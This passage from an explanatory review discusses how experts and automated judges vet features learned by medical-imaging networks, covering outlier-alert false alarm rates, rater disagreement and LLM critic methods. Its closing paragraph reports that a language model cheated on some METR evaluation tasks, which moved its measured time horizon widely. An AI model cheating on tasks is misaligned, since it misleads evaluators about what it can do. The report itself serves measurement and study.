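Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested different levels of explanation on 28 breast cancer clinicians. More explanation did not always improve their trust or their diagnoses. Their performance also did not depend on experience. This is only weak evidence against choosing the most senior reviewer, because 28 people are too few to rule out a difference.

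Written explanations may not solve the problem. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested text, heatmaps and both together in a large user study where the predictions and the explanations could each be wrong. Explanations helped when they and the prediction were both right or both wrong. But correct explanations misled people into accepting wrong predictions. For example, a text might accurately describe a shadow on the lung and so make a wrong diagnosis seem well founded.

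*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, which suggests that in most applications, adding explanations did not let people and AI together do better than either alone unless the explanation helped the person check the answer. For example, a heatmap over thin bones doesn't help a doctor check for pneumonia.

### How often an unusual decision is a mistake

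The closest measurements of how often a statistical outlier is a real error come from clinical records, not model reasoning. Hauskrecht's group developed software that learns the usual care from past patients and raises an alert when a decision departs from it. They applied it to the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients, and a panel of experts assessed 222 of the alerts. The experts judged 25% to 66% of these alerts correct, depending on the type of decision, and the share was highest among the strongest outliers.

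In a later evaluation, *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, intensive care physicians assessed 400 alerts from 24,658 admissions. The alerts were about medications or laboratory tests that doctors would usually have ordered but had not. The physicians judged 52% of the alerts correct. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, warns that unusual care "may be intended and justified".

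Liu and Hauskrecht (2021), in *Event Outlier Detection in Continuous Time*, separate two kinds of unusual care: an action that was not expected and an expected action that is missing. Their method learns λ₀(t), the rate at which an action normally occurs at time t, given what has already happened to the patient. An action is more suspicious the lower λ₀ is when it occurs. For a gap with no action, they add up the rate over the whole gap:

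> S = ∫ λ₀(t) dt
>
> chance of a gap at least this long in normal care = e^(−S)

Suppose doctors normally repeat a blood test at a constant rate of 0.25 per hour, or once every four hours on average. After 12 hours without a test, S is 3 and the chance of a gap at least that long is about 5%.

They also derive a limit on false alarms for unexpected actions. Suppose the method flags any action whose normal rate is below a threshold τ, and a separate process, such as error, produces extra actions at a constant rate λ₁. Then

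> share of flags that are false alarms ≤ τ / (τ + λ₁)

If τ and λ₁ are both 0.01 per hour, at most half the flags are false alarms. If errors are ten times rarer, up to 91% of the flags can be false alarms. The guarantee therefore depends on how common errors are, which nobody knows in advance. With an outlier detector for model reasoning, the share of false alarms similarly depends on the ratio of rare shortcuts to rare valid strategies, which is also unknown in advance.

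Liu and Hauskrecht took the 24 strongest outliers from intensive care records and searched each patient's notes for evidence that supported or contradicted the doctors' decision. They called an outlier relevant if the evidence contradicted the decision, and probably relevant if the available data did not support the decision but were incomplete.

| | Relevant | Probably relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
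| **Unexpected action** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Expected action missing** | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Half of the unexpected actions turned out to be justified. In one, the patient had rare conditions that the method had no information about, so appropriate care looked abnormal. This case is the closest parallel to a rare valid strategy. An outlier strategy also resembles an unexpected action more than a missing one, because the model relies on something it seldom uses. But with only 12 cases of each kind, the difference between unexpected and missing actions could be chance. The researchers also reviewed the records themselves and did not include unflagged decisions for comparison.

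These studies suggest that between a third and three quarters of alerts about unusual care may be false alarms, depending on what the software monitors. The figures can't be applied to neural networks, because doctors usually have a reason for what they do, whereas training a network doesn't favor a real sign over an equally predictive artifact.

### What happens with rare diseases and second opinions

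Experts may also have less reliable material to work with when a disease is rare. In *Import What You Need*, Chen, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write short summaries of diagnoses, each with a definition and a list of likely complications. Two physicians independently checked 240 summaries without knowing how the researchers had produced them or how well they worked.

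| | Common diagnoses | Rare diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct definition** | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| **All listed complications correct** | 96.7% | 90.8% |
| **Adequate list of complications** | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| **Major error** | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Each group had 120 summaries, and the difference in the last row, one major error versus three, could easily be chance. The other rows all point the same way, though the differences are modest. The audit measured the language model's mistakes, not the physicians'. The physicians could have overlooked more errors in the rare diagnoses if they knew less about them. They settled disagreements by discussion, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often these occurred.

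In *Detecting Patient Deterioration Early Using Continuous Heart rate and Respiratory rate Measurements*, two intensive care physicians marked alarms on sensor data from patients in hospital with COVID-19. Both physicians marked only 6 of the 62 alarms, or about 10%. This measure ignores the long stretches that neither of them marked, so it makes their disagreement look worse than it was. Still, a hospital that asked only one of them would have received a very different list depending on which one it chose. The two dermatologists who audited skin classifiers agreed much more, perhaps because describing a difference between two images is easier than deciding when a change is serious.

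### Two opposite errors

An expert can accept a shortcut because it looks plausible, which leaves it in the network. An expert can also reject a real sign because it is unfamiliar, which can lead the developer to remove valid evidence. Making experts more suspicious reduces the first error but is likely to increase the second. The remedies in the table can reduce both.

| Remedy | Against accepting a plausible shortcut | Against rejecting an unfamiliar sign |
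|---|---|---|
| **Blinding** | The expert describes the feature before learning the model's answer | The expert doesn't know that a detector flagged the feature as unusual |
| **Independent raters** | One of them may know how the artifact gets into the image | One of them may have seen the sign before |
| **"Undecided" verdict** | Nobody has to approve a feature of unknown origin | Nobody has to reject one |
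| **Follow-up test** | The association may disappear at another hospital | The association may hold in new patients |

Blinding works only if reviewers also see some ordinary strategies, since otherwise they know every case was flagged. It can't make up for knowledge a reviewer lacks, and too much blinding can hide information the reviewer needs to explain a strategy. For example, the doctors who explained why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients had to know that the feature was asthma and how their hospitals treated pneumonia patients who had it.

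The benefit of a second rater can be estimated from the earlier example of 135 flags, 45 of them shortcuts and 90 valid. Suppose each rater misjudges 30% of the flags of each type, independently of the other. With two raters, the developer acts only on flags where they agree and marks the rest "undecided".

| | One rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortcuts correctly removed** | about 32 | about 22 |
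| **Valid strategies wrongly removed** | 27 | about 8 |
| **Shortcuts wrongly approved** | about 14 | about 4 |
| **Valid strategies correctly approved** | 63 | about 44 |
| **Undecided** | 0 | about 57 |

Both errors fall by 70%, but more than two fifths of the flags remain unresolved. It is also optimistic to assume that the raters make mistakes independently. Two dermatologists who trained with the same textbooks may both fail to recognise the same sign. If they always made the same mistakes, the developer would still remove 27 valid strategies despite adding the second rater. Raters from different specialties or countries are more likely to make different mistakes. A dermatologist in Japan will probably have seen the parallel ridge pattern more often than one in northern Europe.

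The developer still has to decide what to do with the "undecided" flags. In this example, about 19 of them would be shortcuts and 38 would be valid strategies. Removing them all from the network would eliminate the shortcuts but also lose the valid strategies. As a compromise, the developer could leave them in and have a doctor check each prediction that relies on one, but the Jabbour trial suggests that the doctor would need a clear warning about the feature and a way to verify the diagnosis.

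Only one of the four remedies, a follow-up test, produces new evidence about the feature. The other three make better use of what the experts already know.

### A language model as critic and judge

Expert time is scarce, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues ask experts for a short written description of each class. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then applies that description to individual images.

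Their method first selects the training images on which the network is most confident, assuming that shortcuts are easy to learn and so produce confident predictions. On knee X-rays with planted hospital tags, 56% of the images selected this way contained a tag, compared with 25% of a random selection. The method then computes a heatmap for each image and groups the areas that raised the predicted score into several regions. The vision-language model, acting as a critic, receives the image, the regions, the correct label and the experts' description, and assesses whether each region is relevant. A second prompt, the judge, turns that assessment into a yes-or-no verdict. Finally, the researchers retrain the network with a penalty for relying on the rejected regions.

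This worked well on the planted shortcut. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of knee X-rays rose by about 16 percentage points without a loss in overall accuracy. The quality of the verdicts depended strongly on the model used as critic and judge:

| Model | Rejected regions that contained part of the tag | Gain in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 42% | 9 points |
| **GPT-4o** | 87% | 16 points |
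| **GPT-5** | 100% | 20 points |

Newer models may therefore make few mistakes recognising a letter at the edge of an X-ray. But the table tests only whether the judge rejects the right region when the shortcut is separate from the anatomy. Koebler and colleagues did not expect the critic to tell which parts of the knee matter.

Eighteen people also selected the irrelevant regions, and they agreed with the automated choice in 88% of cases. They had a background in data science and were familiar with medical imaging, so their agreement shows that the automated choices look sensible to people who develop such systems, but clinicians might object to different things.

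On skin images, the judge rejected every region outside the lesion, even where there was no coloured patch. Koebler and colleagues consider this an advantage because it also removes shortcuts that nobody has described, such as slight shadows and reflections. But rejecting all these regions would also remove valid signs that nobody has described. For example, it would teach the network to ignore brown spots on the surrounding skin, which may be a useful clue.

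The rule also makes the opposite error of accepting shortcuts. It counts a region that covers the lesion as relevant, so it would accept a scanner's blue tint inside the lesion as well as a real blue-white veil. The judge cannot mark such cases "undecided". Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that location can't always separate relevant features from spurious ones, and that experts may struggle to describe patterns they have learned intuitively.

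### Valid concepts that nobody listed

SemanticLens, a method published in 2025, works with concepts instead of image regions, so it could in principle distinguish two features in the same place. A second model, trained on images and text, measures how well the images that most strongly activate a neuron match a written description. A developer can then compare the network's concepts with those that experts expect.

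Suppose dermatologists list asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours as valid features, and rulers, band-aids and hair as spurious ones. A neuron that responds to the parallel ridge pattern matches none of these well. If the developer assigns every neuron to the closest description, this one might be grouped with rulers because the pattern has parallel lines. If the developer instead sets a minimum similarity, the neuron remains unmatched and goes to an expert.

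The second approach is safer, as long as "unmatched" means "undecided" and not "spurious". It still saves time because experts don't have to inspect every neuron that responds to an irregular border. But the unmatched group will contain both unfamiliar shortcuts and unfamiliar valid signs, which are the hardest cases to judge. A longer list would help with signs that are rare but known, like the ridge pattern, but it wouldn't have helped with the fat feature in bowel cancer if the pathologists writing the list had never thought of it. Developers could use a language model to extend the list, but the audit by Chen and colleagues suggests that the model's coverage may be least complete for rare diseases.

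### When the verdict changes the measurement

How capable a model appears can also depend on what evaluators count as a legitimate solution. In June 2026, METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours under a stricter ruling on attempts in which the model had cheated, and over 270 hours under a more lenient one. Repeating the tasks would make each estimate more precise, but it would not show which ruling to use.
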